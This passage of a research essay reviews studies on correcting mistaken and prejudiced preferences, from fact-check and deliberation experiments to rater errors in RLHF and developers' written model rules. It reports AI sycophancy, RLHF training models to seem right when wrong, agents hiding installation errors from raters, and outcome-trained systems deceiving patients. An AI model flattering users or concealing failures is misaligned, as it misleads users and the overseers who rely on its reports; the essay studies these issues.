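Correcting a claim can draw attention to its subject. In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) studied 2,480 people in five French regions during the 2017 presidential campaign. One group read misleading statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, about immigration. A second read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the figures, and a fourth read nothing.

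The official figures improved people's knowledge, whether or not they had also read Le Pen's statements. But her statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by 5 points, and adding the official figures did not reduce this gain. The figures alone did not lower her support either, and among people who had overestimated unemployment among migrants, they raised her support by 5 points. Barrera and colleagues think the figures reminded voters of an issue on which they already favoured Le Pen. They surveyed people only once, so the experiment does not show how long these effects lasted.

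The same thing could happen with the hostel. Suppose the town's leaflet lowers A's estimate of the chance of more crime from 0.5 to 0.3, which by itself would raise A's total from −3 to −1. If the leaflet also makes A dwell on crime, so that A now counts a rise in crime as a loss of 15 instead of 10, the total becomes

2 − 0.3 × 15 = −2.5

The correction worked, but a survey would show almost no change in how strongly A objects. To account for this, a learner could ask both groups about crime, so that both have it in mind, and give only one group the answer, as Grigorieff and colleagues did with their five questions.

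The order of questions and the wording of facts can change what people say they want. Alesina and colleagues found that people who answered questions about immigration first wanted a top tax rate about 2 percentage points lower than people who answered questions about tax first. Kanwal and Tran mention a well-known finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures are equivalent. A study that asks people again after correcting their beliefs therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions in the same order.

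People may also accept a fact and change what they demand. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, told Americans how much welfare Mexican immigrants really use. Attitudes barely changed, and Rovelo and colleagues attribute this partly to "shifting goalposts", in which people lower the amount of welfare use they consider acceptable. A resident who learns that refugees commit few crimes might likewise decide that even one would be too many. A stricter standard is not a false belief, so the town could not correct it as it could a new rumour about house prices.

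To give correction the best chance of working, Adida, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *When hearts meet minds*, looked for a fact about refugees that most people did not know and that seemed to matter to their policy views. They chose the amount of security vetting refugees go through, which Americans underestimate. In three studies of nearly 15,000 Americans, learning about the vetting corrected people's beliefs but did not make them feel warmer towards refugees, and there were signs that it made them *less* willing to admit more. A story about a Muslim refugee from Somalia improved feelings and policy views but not knowledge. Combining the two improved every outcome measured.

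This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a belief can accompany a preference without supporting it. It is not decisive, because hearing about security checks may also remind people of terrorism. In other cases, information about the rules can change people's preferences. *Immigration Is Difficult* (2025) reports that American voters became more favourable to legal immigration after learning how hard it is.

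### Conversations with AI systems

An AI system can respond to a person's own reasons, whereas a leaflet gives everyone the same figures. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, and about a quarter of the believers no longer thought the theory more likely true than false. The average fall was just as large two months later.

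In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers told the AI to persuade people without using facts or evidence, and the effect disappeared. This suggests people were responding to the evidence and not just to a patient listener. It also suggests that some corrections fail because a single statistic can do little to change a belief that a person supports with several arguments.

These experiments mainly measured beliefs. Participants also became more willing to challenge other believers, but nobody asked whether they now wanted different policies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured policy views in experiments with about 77,000 people in the United Kingdom and 19 AI models. Conversations with the models changed those views, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models made the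 most factual claims per conversation, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A value learner that talked to A about crime would therefore need to check whether A changed sides, whether what it told A was true, and whether A's estimate moved towards 0.02 without passing it. A system with any stake in the result should not both choose the arguments and count the votes.

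### Simulating an informed public

Researchers can also estimate what an informed public would want without informing anyone. The political scientists Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), used existing American surveys to predict what each respondent would say if they knew as much as the best-informed people who otherwise resembled them.

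1. Give each person a knowledge score *k* from 0 to 1. Althaus used the number of factual questions about politics a person answered correctly, and Bartels used interviewers' ratings of how well informed people seemed.
2. Record other traits, such as age, income, education, religion and party, as *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on.
3. Use the survey answers to estimate how the probability *p* of supporting a policy depends on knowledge and these traits. One common form is

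   log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bk + Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ dⱼkxⱼ

4. Keep the estimated numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and each person's own traits, but set everyone's *k* to 1.
5. Calculate each person's new probability of support, and average the results.

The *d* terms allow the effect of knowledge to vary between people. Without them, the method would assume that learning more shifts rich and poor people's preferences in the same direction, although better information might show them that their interests conflict.

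Here is a simplified version for the hostel. Half of the 100 residents own their homes and half are tenants, and the average knowledge score in each group is 0.5. Support rises steadily with knowledge, from 25 to 35 per cent among owners and from 40 to 60 per cent among tenants. At present, 30 per cent of owners and 50 per cent of tenants are in favour, which makes 40 people. With every score set to 1, the prediction is

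0.35 × 50 + 0.60 × 50 = 47.5

so the hostel would still narrowly lose.

Bartels applied the method to the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that full information would change a typical person's probability of voting for a candidate by about 10 percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have with informed voters. Althaus found that informed opinion on policy questions typically differed from actual opinion by about 7 points.

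The main weakness of the method is that nobody assigned the knowledge at random. People who know a lot about politics also tend to be more interested in it, to trust official sources more, and to have different friends and upbringings. The regression can adjust only for traits that the survey recorded. Suppose residents who already have refugee friends are more in favour of the hostel and also read more about it. They will have higher knowledge scores, and the simulation will count their support as an effect of what they read, even if it came from their friendships, which other residents would not gain by reading the same articles.

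A high score does not guarantee the right knowledge either. A resident could name every minister and still think refugees commit half of all burglaries. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Martin Gilens (2001) told some Americans that the crime rate had been falling, and their support for spending more on prisons fell. The facts had more effect on people with good general knowledge of politics, whom the simulation would have treated as already informed.

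### Informing people and asking them again

A *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people much more information than a survey experiment can. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that advisers on opposing sides have checked. They discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree, and then retake the survey. A separate group answers both surveys without attending, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

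America in One Room brought 523 registered voters together in Texas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. Another 844 people formed the comparison group. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals from their party's politicians. Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed the participants again about a year later and found that they still differed from the comparison group in how they voted and how closely they followed politics. A successor in 2021, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, brought 962 people together online, and their views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions.

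These changes are much larger than any leaflet or video has produced, but not all of them came from correcting facts. Participants learned facts, heard arguments about values, and spent days with people they would not normally meet. A Republican may have changed his mind about refugees because he learned how the country vets them, or because he shared a table with a former refugee. The comparison group shows that the weekend caused the change, but not which part of it did. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing policy may also be more open to changing their minds than those who decline.

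### How many residents would change sides

The hostel example did not show how many residents would change sides if the town told them the true chance of more crime. The table applies the results to a town where 40 of 100 residents are in favour. For effects in standard deviations, it assumes that opinion follows a bell curve, so a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations would bring support to half the town.

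| Evidence | Shift applied | Residents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| True number of immigrants (Hopkins and colleagues) | No consistent change | 40 |
| Video giving the share of immigrants (Alesina and colleagues) | 0.04 standard deviations | 41 |
| Five statistics, first sample (Grigorieff and colleagues) | 0.13 standard deviations | 45 |
| Five statistics, second sample after four weeks (Grigorieff and colleagues) | 0.19 standard deviations | 47 |
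| Simulated informed opinion (Althaus) | 7 points | 47 |
| Deliberation (Republicans in America in One Room) | Opposition halves | Up to 70 |

The rows for Grigorieff and colleagues use the question about legal immigration, where answers changed more than on the other policy questions. In the last row, some of the 30 former opponents might be undecided instead of in favour.

If everyone who changes sides is among the 40 residents like A, between an eighth and a sixth of those 40 would change sides after seeing the five statistics, and up to three-quarters would after deliberation. The earlier guess of a quarter lies between these estimates. None of the figures comes from a vote on a real hostel, and people may react differently to a building on their own street than to a national policy question.

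The small effects do not prove that the other A residents object for reasons like B's. The video from Alesina and colleagues removed less than a third of the average error about the share of immigrants. If removing all of the error had shifted preferences proportionally more, the shift would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.04, and 45 residents would favour the hostel instead of 41. But the people who keep the largest errors may also be the least likely to change their preferences, so this calculation could overstate the shift.

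All these estimates describe groups. If support rises from 40 to 45, at least five people have changed sides, but eight might have moved towards the hostel and three away from it. A learner that has only the average effect can predict the outcome of an informed vote, but it cannot identify which objections rest on a mistake.

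## Mistakes made by people who rate AI systems

Developers who train AI systems on ratings face the same difficulty as the town, because the training data usually record a rater's answer but not the beliefs behind it.

A reward model gives two outputs scores, R₁ and R₂, and usually predicts which one a rater will pick with the Boltzmann rule, which for two options becomes:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R₁ − R₂)))

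Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. With a β of 1, a gap of 1 point means raters pick the higher-scoring output 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a refugee hostel would raise crime. One answer correctly puts the chance at 2 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. If raters share resident A's false belief and choose the second answer 73 per cent of the time, the reward model will score it 1 point higher. The raters wanted an accurate answer and misjudged which one was accurate, but the data don't show this. The reward model therefore scores alarming estimates as if people valued them for their own sake, and a chatbot trained on those scores will pass the false belief on to users who never held it.

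### What raters believe about a system's abilities

A rater can watch everything a system does and still be wrong about what it would do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a poor one, so a rater's choice depends on how well they think the car drives.

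One common model of raters assumes that they judge each action by how well things would go if the system behaved perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replaced perfect behaviour with the behaviour that the rater expects:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(αS₁) / (exp(αS₁) + exp(αS₂)), where S = Σₜ γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ)

A is the *advantage* of action *a* in situation *s*, meaning how much better *a* is than what the rater expects the system to do there. γ gives later steps less weight, and α has the same role as β.

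In the simplest case, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a choice that earns either 10 or −10. If the system will choose well with probability *w*, the risky action has an expected value of 20*w* − 10. A rater who believes *w* is 0.9 values the risky action at 8 and recommends it. If *w* is really 0.4, its expected value is −2, and a system that follows the recommendation does worse on average than one that takes the safe action.

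Dandekar and colleagues also proved that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected total falls short of the best achievable by at most δ / (1 − γ). If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent and that the system obeys every preference.

Results from simulated raters partly supported the idea that accurate beliefs are best. The system had to cross a grid with cliffs, and in some tests it moved at random part of the time. When it never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 1.71 with raters who thought it moved at random 30 per cent of the time. But when it moved at random 10 per cent of the time, its average return was higher with raters who wrongly assumed it never did (3.11) than with raters who knew the correct rate (1.47).

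Dandekar and colleagues then tested real people. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. There were 259 participants in total, and 46 remained in each group after quality checks and balancing.

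People who saw the crash video preferred cautious driving more than people who saw the good-driving video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

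Written comments suggested that the crash video lowered people's opinion of the car. It may also have made them think about accidents, as official figures seem to have made French voters think about immigration. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short video can change ratings, but weaker evidence that it does so only by changing beliefs.

### Agreement, confidence and polish

Raters also make mistakes about the content of answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group to score outputs for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make some outputs assertive and others cautious, and checked a sample for factual errors themselves. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive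 answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them when they should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, though no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

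A second test used 266 misconceptions, with answers that either corrected each one or agreed with it persuasively. A reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeable answer to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the people who supposedly held the misconceptions, so the false answers did not flatter them. Some found the false answers persuasive and had no internet access to check them.

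Training can make raters' mistakes worse, because it favours whatever convinces them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers to reading questions and programming tasks before and after a model was trained on feedback. The paper concluded that training made the model better at seeming right when it was wrong.

More recent experiments confirm that people like agreement. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood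 them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic. But people who discussed policy with the accurate version gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. The lower rating does not show that people preferred false answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed.

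Agreeing with a user is often correct, so raters who prefer agreement are not always making a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in three large datasets of human comparisons by having an AI grader judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus the percentage in which they preferred the answer that agreed less.

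| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the source of the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters favoured agreement mostly where the user was right. Chatbot Arena's users favoured it most where someone's moral or personal claim was wrong, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that resisted such claims. The best current evidence is that raters reward agreement modestly on average, and that how much they reward mistaken agreement depends on who they are and what they are asked. Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the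 user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Reading a rating in the light of the rater's beliefs

One technical response is to work out what the rater believed and interpret the rating accordingly. Suppose a rater prefers a fast drive that saves one minute. If they think one fast drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, the choice implies that avoiding a crash is worth less than 1,000 minutes to them. If they think one in ten does, it implies that avoiding a crash is worth less than ten minutes. The rating could therefore show ordinary impatience or extraordinary recklessness, depending on what the rater believed.

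*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) applies this idea to raters who see only part of what a system does. In its example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error message. A rater who sees no message and assumes the installation succeeded will prefer the hidden failure to one shown in the log, so training will reward the agent for hiding errors.

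Lang and colleagues assume that the rater compares outputs by their expected value, given what the rater thinks happened. They prove that if ordinary training then settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, that behaviour must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would. In overjustification, it sacrifices too much value to stop the rater underestimating its work, like a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor proving that last week's work got done. The theorem covers cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater.

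A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can do better, but not always well enough. For example, when an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so comparing logs can't show how much the rater minds the switching off. Lang and colleagues tried four toy cases with simulated raters. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. They also proved that if the ratings and beliefs together determine the rater's values, a small error in the learner's account of the beliefs causes only a small error in its account of the values.

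In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré simplify the task by describing a rater's beliefs as a short list of features that the rater thinks are present. In one of their examples, a rater overlooks a security flaw in code. Here is a smaller version with invented ratings.

| Program | What the rater notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw | It works | 5 |
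| Works, hidden flaw | It works | 5 |
| Works, obvious flaw | It works but has a flaw | 1 |

A learner that assumes raters notice everything will infer from the first two programs that this rater doesn't mind flaws. A learner that accounts for the missed flaw can't yet infer how much the rater minds flaws, because the rater has not reacted to one. The third program shows that a flaw lowers a program's value to the rater by 4, so the second program is worth 1 to the rater, despite its rating of 5. Given all three ratings, the first learner would average the two flawed programs at 3 and estimate that a flaw lowers a program's value by 2. It would then accept a flaw in return for any improvement worth more than 2, when the rater would want more than 4.

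This approach is weak because it is hard to know what the rater noticed. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could help to represent people's concepts and beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this. A learner that guesses wrongly could also dismiss a sincere judgement. If the rater saw the hidden flaw and considered it harmless, changing the 5 to a 1 would replace the rater's opinion with the learner's.

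### Giving raters better information

The alternative is to inform raters before they answer, which leaves the judgement to them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour throughout training. For raters who see only part of a system's work, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened, or letting raters question the system. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries, and its criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

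Sources help only if raters use them. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web, and found that citations unrelated to a claim increased an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *SciArena* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. These voters favoured relevant, correctly placed citations, and length influenced them less than it did voters in *Search Arena* (coefficients of 0.14 and 0.33).

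Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons made by researchers in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. A typical increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while a typical increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. These raters could look up the sources, but they were also experts answering different questions from the general public, so comparing the two groups does not show how much access alone would improve an ordinary rater's judgement.

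Some claims are too hard for any rater to check in the time available. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, and medical advice by what happens to patients, instead of by raters' approval. They accept that someone must still choose which outcome matters. They also warn that a system trained only on outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

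### Telling error from disagreement

Giving raters better information should reduce their errors but not their genuine disagreements. Counting votes cannot distinguish the two, and developers who treat every minority rating as an error will discard genuine disagreements as well. Hosking and colleagues found that raters agreed much less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a model had refused to answer (0.94). That gap probably reflects the effort of checking facts more than differences in values.

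In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked raters to review their own work. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. If at least one did, the label counted as a legitimate difference, even if others disagreed. The project produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements of them for 500 pairs of sentences.

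This method finds mistakes that people recognise when they look again. It would miss resident A's mistake, because A would reread "crime is likely to rise" and still agree. Finding that kind of error requires outside evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label claims by whether evidence refutes them, experts dispute them, or they rest on faith or values. With these labels, a rating could be corrected for favouring a refuted claim but not for favouring a religious view.

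Prejudice is harder to detect, because a prejudiced rating can look like a description of the post. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked politically diverse Americans how toxic social media posts were and measured their racial attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. This is a correlation, so something else about these people might explain part of it. But a system trained on their labels would learn to suppress posts in African American English and let anti-Black posts through.

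The filters that philosophers have proposed for hostile preferences would have trouble here, because a rater who marks a post as toxic appears to be stating a fact about the post. The rater has not said that anyone should get less of anything, so there is no openly external preference to leave out.

Some of these labels rest on ignorance instead. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those raters were less likely to call it offensive. Some may have mistaken a friendly expression for an insult until they learned about the dialect, which would make them like A. Others may have become more careful about seeming prejudiced, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

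Raters who resemble B would keep their labels after learning about the dialect, and probably after a second round of review too. If they outnumber the others, a majority vote will count their labels as correct and the dissenting ones as errors. Developers could look for such raters by showing all raters the same message in two dialects. Someone who calls only one version toxic is reacting to the dialect, whatever reason they give.

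## What existing preference-learning pipelines do

Developers seldom publish an explicit policy on mistaken or hostile preferences, so outsiders often have to infer one from how developers collect and use people's judgements. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask which people should judge a system's outputs, by what criteria, how to combine their judgements, and how those judgements relate to what people actually want. At each of these points, a developer can address resident A's false belief or resident B's dislike. It can recruit raters who do not share them, tell raters to set them aside, delete answers that express them, let other raters outvote them, or write a rule that overrides the ratings.

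### Choosing and instructing raters

OpenAI published part of the rater instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after testing how well candidates recognised harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. OpenAI therefore tried to keep hostile judgements out partly by screening its raters.

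The instructions were to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. An output that invented facts or promoted a conspiracy theory counted as untruthful, and one that denigrated a group counted as harmful. If a user's question assumed something false, a good output would reject the assumption.

Raters' own knowledge limits how well they can apply these rules about users' mistakes. OpenAI told raters to prioritise helpfulness in the comparisons used to train the model, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and the training did not separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

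### Filtering and combining ratings

When Meta trained Llama 2, its raters chose between two answers and also recorded whether each was safe. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they left out comparisons in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed that people would also find safer answers better. They applied this rule regardless of the rater's reason, so they would have dropped a comparison whether the rater had enjoyed an insult or failed to notice that some medical advice was dangerous.

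Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The system used only the safety score if the prompt was likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety therefore received 0.1 overall. Like Chang's rule for hostile preferences, this is a cut-off rather than a discount, so helpfulness cannot make up for a very low safety score.

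The method of combining people's answers can decide the result even when nobody deletes any. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, which could be chatbot answers X, Y and Z.

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

If each first place earns 2 points and each second place earns 1, Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. If instead the answer with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' next choices count, Z drops out and X beats Y by 12 to 11. Another method compares the answers two at a time. X beats Y by 1 vote, Y beats Z by 3 and Z beats X by 7. These results form a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest victory, X's over Y, and Y wins.

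Suppose a developer decides that the two people in the last row are prejudiced and deletes their rankings. Under the points method, Z falls to 21 points and Y to 22, so Y wins instead of Z. Of the other two methods, one still chooses X and the other still chooses Y. Removing two of the 23 people can therefore change which answer the system learns to give, depending on the voting method. Conitzer and colleagues add that training a single reward model on different people's ratings also combines their preferences, but in a way that is hard to inspect.

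### OpenAI's written rules

Developers now also write down how their systems should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* describes it as a set of guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work with human feedback. The spec's defaults included discouraging hate and not trying to change anyone's mind.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks rules by who can override them. The ban on hateful content about protected groups is a *root* rule, which nobody can override in a conversation. The instruction to present information accurately and objectively is a user-level default, which users and developers can override. OpenAI therefore excludes expressions of hostility more firmly than it corrects factual errors. For example, a developer can have the assistant argue only against affirmative action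 but cannot have it insult an ethnic group. The February 2025 version ranked rules in a similar way, as thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

Under the accuracy default, the assistant should answer factual questions from the best evidence, respect a user's tastes, such as a liking for anchovy ice cream, and usually describe several views of a moral question without choosing one. It should still state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The assistant may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but should not try to persuade the user unless asked. OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. In the hostel case, the assistant would give A the crime figures and leave the decision to A. In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

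Another provision comes closer to setting a preference aside. The assistant should not follow an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and should look for the intention behind the wording. If someone says "clean up my desktop", deleting all their files would be a misunderstanding. Looking for the intention serves the user's existing ends, as in the Megamotors case.

OpenAI goes further when a false belief might harm the person who holds it. Under a root rule, the assistant should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without confirming an ungrounded belief that might worsen the distress. If a user is upset because newscasters seem to be reading their thoughts, the assistant should take the distress seriously and suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust. It should not list reasons the newscasters might be targeting them.

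In a related example from OpenAI, a user who has not slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The assistant should encourage rest and a conversation with someone the user trusts instead of searching for flights. Harsanyi required true preferences to come from a state of mind suited to rational choice, and the example can be read as applying the same requirement. The assistant declines to act on the user's current preference without claiming to know what the user would want after sleeping.

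### Two advertisements for a roommate

OpenAI illustrates its treatment of hostile preferences with two requests for roommate advertisements. When a user wants a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people", the assistant should write the advertisement without the racial exclusion. It should include the condition if another user adds "No parents" instead. In the first case, the assistant does what Harsanyi recommended, counting most of what the user wants and leaving out one part.

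OpenAI's rule depends on which group the request is about, not on whether the user is hostile to that group. A user who excludes white people might hate them, or might have a false belief about them that one conversation could correct. A user who excludes parents might despise them. The rule gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples of groups. The list is open-ended and does not mention refugee status, so it is unclear whether a user could advertise for a roommate with the words "No refugees".

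The rule also applies more to what people write than to what they want. B could ask for a polite argument against the hostel that mentions only traffic, and the assistant should generally supply it, because OpenAI wants it to argue for positions across the range of opinion. A user with A's false belief might ask for a leaflet calling all refugees criminals, and the ban on demeaning language could stop the assistant from writing it. The assistant would then help B, who dislikes refugees, but refuse a user who is only mistaken about them.

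A separate root rule requires the assistant to apply the same standards to everyone. If it gives a proof of Pythagoras's theorem 5 out of 5 when the student is called Mike, it should not give the same proof 4.5 when the student is called Maria. The rule is useful against prejudice a model has absorbed from raters, because a developer can change the name and compare the scores without knowing any rater's motives. OpenAI does not want fairness to prevent discussion of real differences, so the assistant should still answer a question about average test scores by ethnicity.

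All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the document.

### Other developers' principles

Anthropic's original constitutional AI method also replaced some ratings with principles written by people. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, a language model revises its answers to fit these principles. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its judgements train the reward model. Raters' prejudices no longer enter through these comparisons, but the judging model's own false beliefs and biases can.

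The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer and relies more on the model's judgement. In it, Anthropic asks its AI model, Claude, to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome, to avoid creating false impressions, and to volunteer information that a user would probably want. Claude should also look beyond the literal request to the user's deeper goals. It can voice concerns about how a user wants to do something, but it should respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. Like OpenAI, Anthropic deals with a mistaken preference mainly by informing the person who has it.

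The constitution comes close to an informed-preference test in one place, where Anthropic says that a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. But someone who has said they want to improve their skills might not endorse Claude doing all the work for them.

Anthropic forbids Claude to help a business discriminate illegally against its users, whatever the business instructs. Hateful content is not among the few things Claude must never produce, so Claude is supposed to weigh requests for it by their likely harms and benefits, including their effects on fairness and on vulnerable groups. This lets Claude consider why someone is asking, which a fixed ban would not, but it also makes the result harder to predict.

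Under Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app, Gemini should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and should not produce content that incites discrimination. Kazeev and Phan argue that nearly all leading developers already accept that some common human preferences should not pass into AI systems. They point out that people tolerate a good deal of deception in sales and politics, whereas developers treat deception by an AI system as a defect to reduce. They think that in practice developers hold their systems to a somewhat higher standard of integrity than society's, so an assistant will draft a persuasive sales pitch but will not invent a testimonial.

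### Principles written by the public

Companies have also asked the public what the rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise for which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 Americans. Participants could propose principles for a chatbot and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

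The organisers removed statements they considered hateful, along with those that were nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicated or technically impossible to apply. This openly excluded some hostile preferences before the vote. The organisers had no similar rule for statements based on a false belief, so it was left to other participants to vote against those.

The exercise used software called Polis, which sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To find principles that both groups supported, the organisers used a score that is roughly the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. If 95 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores

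0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

whereas a statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49. This prevents a large group from imposing its prejudices on a smaller one that rejects them. But a misconception or prejudice that 80 per cent of both groups share scores 0.64, higher than either.

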